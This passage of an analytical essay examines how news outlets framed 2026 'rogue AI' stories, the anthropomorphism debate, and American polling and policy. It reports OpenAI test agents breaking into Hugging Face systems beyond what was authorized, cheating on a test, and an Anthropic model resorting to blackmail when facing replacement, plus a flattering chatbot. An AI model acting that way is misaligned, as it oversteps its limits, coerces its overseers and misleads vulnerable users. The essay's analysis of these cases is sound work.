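| TechRadar: agents formed a "swarm" and "did whatever it took" | Motive and alien | Left out | Named | Included |
| Columbia Journalism Review: "AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'" | Dismissive | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Six headlines chosen as illustrations cannot show how common any of this was, but they do show that a headline can name a company without holding it responsible. In Fatimah's version, OpenAI reports what happened and the model is the one that acts. Similarly, a headline from the American station ABC7, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, has OpenAI reporting that its technology "acted on its own". A study that counted mentions of companies would record both headlines as naming the responsible party.

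### The chatbot that "admitted" it

Describing chatbots as caring also caused controversy. In July 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* sent subscribers an alert that began "In a stunning moment of self reflection" and said that "ChatGPT admitted to fueling a man's delusions". The man, a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum, had come to believe during conversations with the chatbot that he had found a way to travel faster than light. It told him he was fine when he showed signs of distress, and he later went to the hospital several times. ChatGPT wrote the admission after the man's mother asked it to report what had gone wrong.

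The question assumed that something had gone wrong, much as Blake Lemoine's question to LaMDA had introduced the comparison with death. A chatbot asked a question like this will usually give an account of its faults, whether or not that account explains what happened.

*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* argues that the alert made a company's failure look like a machine's journey of self-discovery. The *Journal*'s own article reported facts about company decisions that the alert left out. OpenAI had announced in April that it was withdrawing changes that made its model too flattering, and the man's conversations took place in May. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, told the newspaper that companies were trading off work on this problem against releasing new models.

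The commentary's claim that ChatGPT has no behavior, only "outputs", goes too far in the other direction. The chatbot repeatedly reassured a man in distress, and OpenAI needed to detect and change that pattern. Engineers call such a pattern "behavior" without implying that the system has feelings, and reporters would find the harm harder to describe without the word.

How the alert affected readers is unknown. People surveyed by Gray and colleagues wanted to punish characters they thought could plan and control themselves, and to protect those they thought could feel. A remorseful chatbot appears to have both abilities, so its apology could either attract blame or reduce it. The experiments that found humanlike wording had almost no effect used product descriptions and neutral explainers, not confessions.

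At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton called on developers to give AI "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a baby's control over its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, so people may stay safe among more intelligent machines only if those machines care about them. He said he did not know how engineers could build such instincts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who attended the same conference, disagreed and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

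The *Journal*'s alert attributed remorse to a product already on sale. Hinton was proposing a property for future systems, which makes sense only if developers cannot yet count on today's systems to have it. Both frame AI as caring, but Hinton's version suggests greater danger and offers a remedy, which is to change what machines pursue instead of only restraining them. His image also casts humanity as a baby, which leaves legislators and voters little to do, and this seems close to Li's objection.

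### The AP's advice and the case for it

On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press Stylebook, the guide that many American newsrooms follow, posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives them human characteristics. The advice dated from 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that August that the AP was adding a chapter on covering AI. In the AP's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir told journalists to avoid humanlike language and gendered pronouns and to remember that people with biases and aims build these systems. The 2026 post added a flat statement about what the machines are, which caused most of the dispute.

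The Stylebook itself treats AI as able to act. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reported in May that the new edition defined an AI agent as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. This definition creates no contradiction if a system can act without having a mind. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that news coverage of language models made the same distinction, presenting the technology as an agent far more often than as a thinker.

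In the *Columbia Journalism Review* column, Anika Collier Navaroli argues that companies remove accountability for flaws that people designed when they give their products human qualities, and that journalists who borrow the language add to the problem. She also passes on the rest of the AP's advice, which is to explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect. Brookings, a Washington research institute, has similarly argued that operational wording supports stronger accountability and procurement.

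Navaroli also compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi on vacation by remembering from an earlier trip how such passwords work. Nobody, Navaroli argues, would call that escaping containment. The comparison is of limited help because the child used a network that guests may use, while OpenAI's agents entered systems that belonged to somebody else. Navaroli attributes the child's success to skill and "a ton of motivation", so this explanation relies on a motive too.

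Nanna Inie, who led the team that tested humanlike product descriptions, and Emily Bender, the team's linguist, propose more ambitious changes. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing software by its function and assigning agency to the people who use it. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", and a model's "goal" becomes its "success condition". For "AI agent" they propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the acronym is unappealing. They concede that some of their phrases are clunky, but consider it an advantage if writers have to stop and think. Their earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that the changes would make readers trust AI less, but their argument doesn't depend on that, because they also want people to discuss clearly what the technology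 does and when to use it.

In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, published in *The New York Times*, Leif Weatherby (2026), who teaches at New York University, accepted that some humanlike language is harmless, such as saying that a dog loves its owner. Weatherby objected to humanlike language that begins in AI research and spreads to headlines and policy proposals. One example was a paper by Anthropic researchers, who compared a model that learns to cheat and then misbehaves more widely to Edmund in *King Lear*, who decides to be as wicked as people take him to be. Weatherby acknowledged that models keep doing things that would count as crimes in other circumstances, but worried that panic would prevent rational regulation. In a related article in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* in November, *AI needs a new vocabulary*, Davis argued that attributing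 intentions to machines can exaggerate the threat from them.

### Replies from the AI companies

People who work at the three leading American AI companies quickly objected to the post. Landymore (2026), who openly sided with the AP, collected their objections for the website Futurism in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Landymore wrote that Alan Rozenshtein, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, "fumed". Rozenshtein's post, in which he doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements", reads more like mild irony.

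Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people often use such words without believing them literally, and that a style guide should distinguish this from literal use. The example is weaker than the argument, because Optimus Prime is a fictional character who mourns within the story, and no manufacturer's liability is at stake. But the argument also applies to the ordinary remark that a phone "thinks" it is in another time zone.

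Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejected the AP's claim itself. He wrote that AIs "*clearly* think and understand" and that any definition of thinking is bad if it excludes a system that can by itself solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He called avoiding humanlike language a "pathology".

Ball's argument applies to only two of the four verbs on the AP's list. Solving a hard problem is good evidence of thinking and understanding, if those words name abilities. It is no evidence of feeling, and whether it is evidence of wanting depends on what wanting is. The AP put all four verbs in one sentence, as though either all of them applied or none did.

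All three critics work for companies that gain when the public finds AI impressive, but a person's employer does not predict their opinion on this question very well. The dispute had begun by August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a plain-English account of the Hugging Face incident. He called groups of agents "civilizations" and described the shutdown of one generation in terms of death. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes the reactions. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but called the language "dangerously misleading". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wanted researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing". Shevlin, also at Google DeepMind, replied to another critic that there were "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism",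 because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. At OpenAI, the chief executive Sam Altman described the technology as a tool, while a researcher who posts as Roon argued that thinking of it in human terms was better preparation for the future.

### When talk of goals predicts something

Neither side of the dispute consistently applied a test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires is justified when this predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. People can say a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but anybody who knows how thermostats work can predict what it will do without that word. For more complicated systems, people often have no better way to make predictions. Dennett thought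 that having a belief involves little more than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree and hold that real wanting requires something further, such as feeling, but a reporter can use the test without settling that question.

OpenAI's August account contains a good case for describing agents in terms of what they want and believe. Many of the agents found the correct answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards. They continued because they had read about a stricter marking rule under which the answer alone would not count, though OpenAI's version of the test did not have that rule. Bender and Inie would replace "goal" with "success condition", but the agents had already met the actual success condition, so someone who knew only that condition would have expected them to stop. Their continued attacks are what one would expect if they wanted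 to pass and wrongly believed that they had not yet done so.

A writer could avoid both verbs by explaining that the agents' working text contained an incorrect description of the marking and that their later actions followed from it. This wording is accurate and perhaps better, but it is longer and still attributes a false belief to the agents.

The blackmail test gives a more mixed result. The model resorted to blackmail more often when the emails implied that its replacement did not share its values, which should have made no difference if it simply wanted to survive. Anthropic also found that concern for its own survival did not seem to affect its ordinary work. The motive in Nolan's headline therefore predicts fairly well what the model did in one scenario, where the blackmail rate was a high 84 percent. It predicts little about what the model will do elsewhere, although the BBC's "if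 told it will be removed" implies a general rule.

Remorse fails the test altogether. A person who sincerely admits a fault is less likely to repeat it, but a chatbot's reply in one conversation does not by itself change the model that other users talk to. The *Journal*'s "admitted" led readers to expect an improvement that the exchange could not bring about. Readers can predict nothing more from Patel's "civilizations" than from "groups of cooperating agents". Dennett would probably have objected to such language too. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he warned against "counterfeit people", machines that pass for human, and wanted governments to outlaw making them.

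### Hiding the company, hiding the event

Motive words did obscure OpenAI's part in the incident. OpenAI said in August that it ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it gives its public products, that an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, and that nobody at the company connected the events until July 20, nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The phrase "went rogue" gives readers no reason to ask about any of this. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at Media Lab Bayern, a media innovation program in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that the phrase lets a company blame the model instead of its own experiment. He attributed the wording to the companies, but "rogue" came largely from reporters.

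But removing the motive from a headline does not put the company back in it. Leistner's headline attributes no wish to the model and blames fiction, and the *Columbia Journalism Review* headline mentions neither a motive nor a company. A headline can also describe AI agents in humanlike terms and still say what the company did, as in "OpenAI took nine days to trace a break-in by its own test agents." It is uncertain whether readers would then blame OpenAI more, since Petersen and Almor found no reliable average effect of wording on blame.

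Avoiding words about motives can also leave out important facts. Woodward was right that OpenAI had asked for hacking, since the test prompted the models to pursue complex attacks. But OpenAI had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead. The description "It was asked to do something, and it did it" omits the part of the event that worries people who study AI safety. Much of the disagreement over "rogue" arises because the word can mean either rebelling against a task, which the agents did not do, or going well outside what anyone had authorized, which they did.

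Casey Newton drew this distinction in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a July response to readers who had told him that agents have no agency and so give no cause for worry. Newton had at first seen value in resisting humanlike language, because such language can excuse the people who build the systems. He argued that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that the incident demonstrated both. To readers who said the models had merely learned from science fiction, he answered that self-fulfilling fiction ought to make people more worried. Newton discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

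Reporters can describe most of this while following the AP's advice. "Broke into", "searched for" and "copied" describe actions, and a reporter can quote an agent's reasoning as text without endorsing it. Bender and Inie's rules are harder to follow here, because they assign agency to the people using a system, and no person chose Hugging Face as a target. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" is a fair statement about liability, but it would lead readers to imagine an employee giving the order.

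### Whether danger talk is marketing

Many critics dismiss reports of dangerous AI as advertising. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (September 2026), Karl Bode argued that "doomsday rhetoric" helps technology companies overstate what their software can do, prepares the way for laws that protect them from competitors, distances executives from their bad decisions and distracts the public from other harms. EPIC, an American privacy organization, adds that news outlets also profit because frightening headlines attract readers.

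Critics can find some support in OpenAI's July statement, which stressed the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to them. It also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive on the value of open collaboration, which is central to Hugging Face's business. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at the software company Box, observed that both companies came out of it looking great. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

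Even so, there is good evidence that the event was not a stunt. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it five days before OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and predicted questions about liability. OpenAI then brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, investigated separately and published their own report. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies who had reason to expose a stunt, treated the hack as real in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* and predicted more like it.

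The claim that the incident was marketing also attributes a motive, but to a company instead of a machine, and it should meet the same standard. A company that staged or welcomed the incident would presumably want to talk about it. But Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The invitation at the end of OpenAI's statement fits the marketing explanation better. Newton allowed that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of extraordinary capability, but doubted that the gain would outweigh the damage from a model the company could not control.

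The word "marketing" also covers conflicting criticisms. Hutchins thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in weakening its models' restrictions, isolating them badly and failing to watch them. That criticism depends on the break-in being real and serious. Bode complained that the press was telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Neither Anthropic's report on the blackmail test nor OpenAI's reports on the break-in claimed that a model was conscious. Bode treated a claim about danger as a claim about consciousness and so could reject both at once, but a system can do serious damage without being aware of anything.

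It is also unclear whether frightening the public benefits AI companies. Klingebiel, who accused them of using the mythology of science fiction, blamed them for the protests against data centers and said that talk of dangerous, job-destroying machines does not make people enthusiastic about AI. Polls that fall found most Americans worried about the technology. Reports of danger could still attract investors and security customers while putting off everyone else. Testing that would require data on sales, investment and public opinion from before and after such announcements, and none of the critics offered any.

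## American polls during the "rogue AI" coverage of 2026

At least seven American polls asked about AI in September 2026. That month, reporters were still covering the break-in at Hugging Face when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed. If this kind of coverage makes people more afraid of AI, polls taken after it should show more fear than polls taken before.

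Researchers call this a natural experiment, because an event they did not arrange serves as the experimental treatment. The best natural experiments include people the event did not reach. The September 2026 warnings appeared everywhere at once, so there is no obvious group of such people, and researchers can only compare earlier answers with later ones. That works only if pollsters asked enough people the same question both times and little else was changing their minds. Few of the September polls repeated an earlier question. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare and that most surveys cover a single point in time.

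### Opinion before the summer of 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The share who felt more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, while most of the rise among older people came in the first two years. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ended on June 28, 2026, more than two weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

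The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked people a more pointed question, how concerned they are that AI could bring about "the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43 percent that November and 36 percent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs's report of the later poll. Concern rose again during 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

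April 2023 is a poor baseline for calm opinion because the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared the month before. The later fall to 36 percent is too large to be sampling error. Worry about extinction can evidently fade while AI keeps improving, perhaps because news coverage turned to other topics or people got used to chatbots that did them no obvious harm.

Other evidence suggests that people's image of AI had been getting friendlier. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng, who also led the AnthroScore study, and colleagues asked a nationally representative American sample to describe AI with a metaphor. They collected more than 12,000 answers over 12 months, sorted them into 20 common metaphors and used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each one made AI seem. Over the year, humanlikeness scores rose 34 percent and warmth scores 41 percent.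 The metaphors and scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. These results fit better with the criticism that humanlike language makes people too trusting than with the criticism that it makes them afraid. The study predates the stories about rogue agents, so it cannot show whether those stories changed the metaphors.

### The three-point rise

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39 percent of 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36 percent in August and was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. The interviews, which ended on September 20, followed the resignation and Amodei's essay.

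The poll had a margin of error of 3 points, but that margin applies to a single figure from a single poll. A change is the difference between two estimates, and both contain error. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, then

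SE = √[ (0.36 × 0.64)/1,277 + (0.39 × 0.61)/1,277 ] ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.8 points, which is larger than the change itself. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not moved at all, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12 percent of the time.

Those figures slightly understate the uncertainty. Pollsters weight their answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education and other traits, which usually makes the estimates less precise. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July, reported a design effect of 1.67, so its estimates were about as uncertain as those from a simple random sample of 790 people. With the same design effect, the margin of error on the Reuters/Ipsos change would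 be about 4.8 points. Even without weighting, a pollster would need about 4,100 people in each survey to detect a true 3-point change four times out of five.

The same mistake is easy to make over longer periods. RealClearPolling wrote in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Americans "increasingly believe" the federal government will be unable to regulate AI properly, citing a Fox News poll in which the share expressing confidence in it fell from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent. With samples of around 1,000, that change is also within sampling error.

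The Reuters/Ipsos comparison still makes a very large shift unlikely. If a month of stories about rogue agents and extinction had turned a tenth of the population against AI, the poll would almost certainly have shown a bigger rise.

### Other questions asked more than once

In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53 percent, according to Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The March sample of 1,397 had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so the results are compatible with a rise of up to about 3 points but not a large one. However, people may well think of jobs and schoolwork when asked about their daily lives, and a story about AI agents breaking into a company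 need not affect that judgment.

The largest changes in Quinnipiac University's figures came before the September 2026 coverage. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, similarly found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, though this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40 percent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that the share who are angry about AI grew from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Anyone who compared 2025 with September 2026 would wrongly attribute to that month's coverage a change that had mostly happened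 before it.

The widely reported finding that most adults think AI is moving too fast was also not new. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent of 2,140 adults held this view in an AP-NORC Center survey conducted from September 24 to 28. YouGov (2026) had found 71 percent in a poll for *The Economist* in May, before any of the summer's incidents, and a Fox News poll had found 59 percent in January. These pollsters use different samples and methods, so the figures do not show a rise followed by a fall, but there is no sign of a jump in September.

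### How the question changes the answer

Between a quarter and three quarters of Americans fear that AI could end humanity, depending on how the pollster asks. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, *NEW POLL*, 2026). In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted by Public First from September 13 to 15, 17 percent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a 2026 survey, YouGov asked about the danger from "a technology" without naming AI.

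| Poll | When | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarketingProfs, on YouGov | Late 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| YouGov | 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Anadolu Agency, on Politico | September 2026 | At least a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity | 37% |
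| Anadolu Agency, on Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. People can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. Jain's question is harder to agree with because it requires a judgment of probability. Politico's result depends mainly on whether "moderate" counts, since there is no majority without it. On September 10, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", which measures plausibility but not how worried people are.

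Leaving out a middle answer has a similar effect. A CNN poll by the research firm SSRS asked 1,206 adults on September 16 and 17 whether AI's rapid growth made them more fearful and concerned or more hopeful and excited. Three quarters chose fear and concern, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). Pew's 52 percent is much lower, but Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. If those people had been forced to choose and had split evenly, Pew's figure would have been about 70 percent. The different answer options could therefore explain most of the gap between the two polls, even if opinion did not change between June and September.

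Support for halting AI also depends on the alternatives a poll offers, because many people who want to slow down will choose a pause if the only other choice is full speed. In Politico's poll, 48 percent said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31 percent favored continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

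Some questions steer people more openly. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether AI could soon be "used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons of mass destruction and "blackmailing users" as examples. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 percent answered yes. The question itself included frightening examples, and a person worried only about email fraud could also reasonably say yes.

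Estimates of how much voters care about AI vary just as widely. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's article listed AI among their two most important issues. Those who thought extinction likely hardly differed. They made up 27 percent of voters, and nearly all of them (25 percent of voters) left AI off their list. In the CNN poll, nearly two thirds of registered voters said AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. Voters may have come to care more between June and September, but it is also much easier to call an issue very important than to rank it in the top two.

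### Polls as news stories

Reporters sometimes reworded the questions again. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) stated that 90 percent of Americans were more fearful than excited about AI's rapid development. CNN's figure for that question was three quarters, and the figure of nearly nine in ten came from a separate question about AI surpassing human intelligence. Kim (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, opened with the same nine in ten but then correctly reported the results separately, with 88 percent concerned about AI surpassing human intelligence and 82 percent about AI fundamentally changing how people live.

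Press coverage also distorted Politico's results. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented "at least a moderate risk" as fear, and Landymore's headline described the majority as "terrified", but 26 of those 63 points came from people who had called the risk moderate. International Business Times reported that two thirds of Americans had rated the risk "moderate". A reader who saw only the first two stories would think the public was more frightened than the polls found, which could make fear seem like the normal reaction.

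### Misuse or machines that act alone

When Quinnipiac asked respondents in September which concerned them more, 52 percent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. These results are compatible, because someone can worry about both dangers and still consider misuse the bigger one.

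This is surprising for a month in which "rogue" agents were in the headlines. If the public had adopted the press's framing of AI as alien and driven by its own motives, more people would presumably have picked the machines. The result is closer to what Ryazanov and colleagues found in the news after ChatGPT's release, where much of the growth in coverage of danger came from stories about people using AI for specific abuses. Still, a third of the public is a large group, and without an earlier measurement nobody can tell whether it grew over the summer.

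Neither of the question's options fits the Hugging Face case well, either. Nobody used the agents to attack Hugging Face, so "misuse" is the wrong word, but the agents were acting on a task from OpenAI, which supervised them badly. A respondent who mainly blamed OpenAI might have chosen either option, or neither.

### People who followed the news

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Reuters did not report their answers separately from those of the other 31 percent, so the two groups cannot be compared. Even if the followers were more worried, that could be because worried people read more about AI. The question was also about the companies' warnings, not the stories about agents, so it could not identify who had read that an AI went rogue.

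The closest available stand-in for news exposure is self-rated knowledge of AI, but it is a poor one because people also learn about AI at work or by using it. Quinnipiac University found in March that 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The gap narrows to 79 percent against 70 percent when people who were somewhat concerned are included, and the total was 83 percent in both of the groups in between. Knowing more seems to go with stronger feelings more than with a change of side, since people who said they knew a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited. YouGov's late 2024 survey also found more concern among the most knowledgeable, 49 percent of whom were concerned about extinction, against 36 percent overall.

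A country with calmer coverage would make a better comparison, but Britain, the obvious candidate, had the same warnings. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduced its September results by mentioning that week's warnings. An older British series shows how a trend can mislead without a comparison country. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported that 7 percent of Britons named AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction in February 2022 and 17 percent did so in 2023, after the extinction statement. YouGov linked the increase to the headlines. AI was the only cause on the list that more people chose, so a general rise in pessimism is an unlikely explanation. But ChatGPT was also released during those 15 months, so the rise could reflect people's own experience of the technology.

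### Events, frames and politics

Even a perfect before-and-after poll could not show whether the reporters' words or the events had changed people's minds. Anyone who read in July that an AI "went rogue" also learned that OpenAI's models had broken into another company, which would worry many people however newspapers described it. The researcher's resignation and Amodei's essay were also events, and in both, an insider said that AI was dangerous. A survey experiment could separate the effect of the wording from that of the events by describing the break-in with and without motive language, but none of the September polls seems to have included one.

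The midterm elections were also weeks away, and voters were arguing about data centers, electricity prices and water. Many Republicans heard President Trump, a politician they trusted, oppose slowing AI development and call the warnings a hoax.

Differences between liberals and conservatives are the best evidence that events alone do not determine opinion. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same incidents, so the difference must come from something else, such as their choice of news sources, trust in the president or views of technology companies. News frames could explain part of it, but the poll cannot show how much.

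Republicans may have responded to Trump on the question of AI's pace. In May, YouGov's poll for *The Economist* found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In September, AP-NORC found 76 and 54 percent. The Republican difference is only suggestive because the two pollsters use different panels. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a much larger partisan gap than the May poll, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

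### Distrust of the companies

Americans agree much more about rules than about what AI might do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Only a third were more concerned about autonomous agents than about misuse. Even if all of that third supported the standards, another 53 percent of Americans supported them without considering autonomous agents the greater danger.

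Distrust of the people in charge is a plausible reason. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". Someone who thinks this way has a reason to want rules whether AI systems have aims of their own or are ordinary software.

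Distrust was also growing before the September stories. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who thought AI's developers did not represent their interests rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 47 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, though that change is close to the margin of error. In the British survey from before ChatGPT, many people who felt unable to influence AI likewise complained about companies and politicians.

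The totals do not prove that distrust of the leaders produces support for the standards. Because 74 percent of Americans distrust the leaders and 86 percent support the standards, at least 60 percent must do both, but about 64 percent would do both even if the two opinions were unrelated. Distrust also cannot be the whole explanation. Even if everyone who distrusted the leaders supported the standards, about four in ten of those who trusted them would have to support the standards too. By the same arithmetic, fear cannot be the whole explanation either, since about four in ten of the people unconcerned about human survival must also support the standards.

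Quinnipiac could test the idea by breaking down support for regulation by trust in the leaders and by fear of autonomous agents. If trust made the larger difference, stories exposing a company's negligence would probably build more support for regulation than stories about a machine's wish to survive.

Many Americans seem to believe AI executives' warnings about the danger but not trust the executives to act on them. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. So at most about a quarter of the public had accepted the dismissive framing, and some of those people may still think AI is dangerous for other reasons.

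## From news coverage to AI policy

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would regulate the most advanced AI systems, despite broad public support for such rules. Officials follow the news, but they also hear from experts, lobbyists and voters, and they and the AI companies generate much of the news. This makes it much harder to isolate how coverage affects policy than how it affects readers.

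### Stories sent to state legislators

In late 2021, political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023) reports the results. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank, for comparison. Each kind had a version about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

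The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the comparison emails and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the increase from stories as 30 percent. These are relative increases, so if 6 offices in 100 had responded to the comparison email, a 34 percent increase would mean about 8 in 100.

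Legislators were as interested in ethical themes as in economic ones, regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states that had less experience with AI legislation. That last result suggests stories may have less effect now, since few legislators are still new to the subject.

The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the experiment is good evidence that a story can get an official's attention. It is weak evidence about news frames, because the stories came from a think tank and the examples the researchers describe were about an arrested man and a rivalry between countries, not a machine with its own aims. Clicking on a link also doesn't commit a legislator to anything.

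Politicians may respond less to news stories than to signs that voters care. For *Which information do politicians pay attention to*, researchers emailed more than 6,000 Danish candidates a link to a tailored report. Each invitation highlighted public concern about a problem, rival parties' attention to it, news stories about it or statistics on it. Candidates opened the report most often when the invitation highlighted statistics (26.9 percent) or public concern (26.5 percent). The reports were not about AI, but if the pattern holds there, a poll finding that most Americans fear extinction may impress a legislator more than the stories that preceded it, and the wording of the poll's questions would matter as much as the wording of the headlines.

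### Who follows whom

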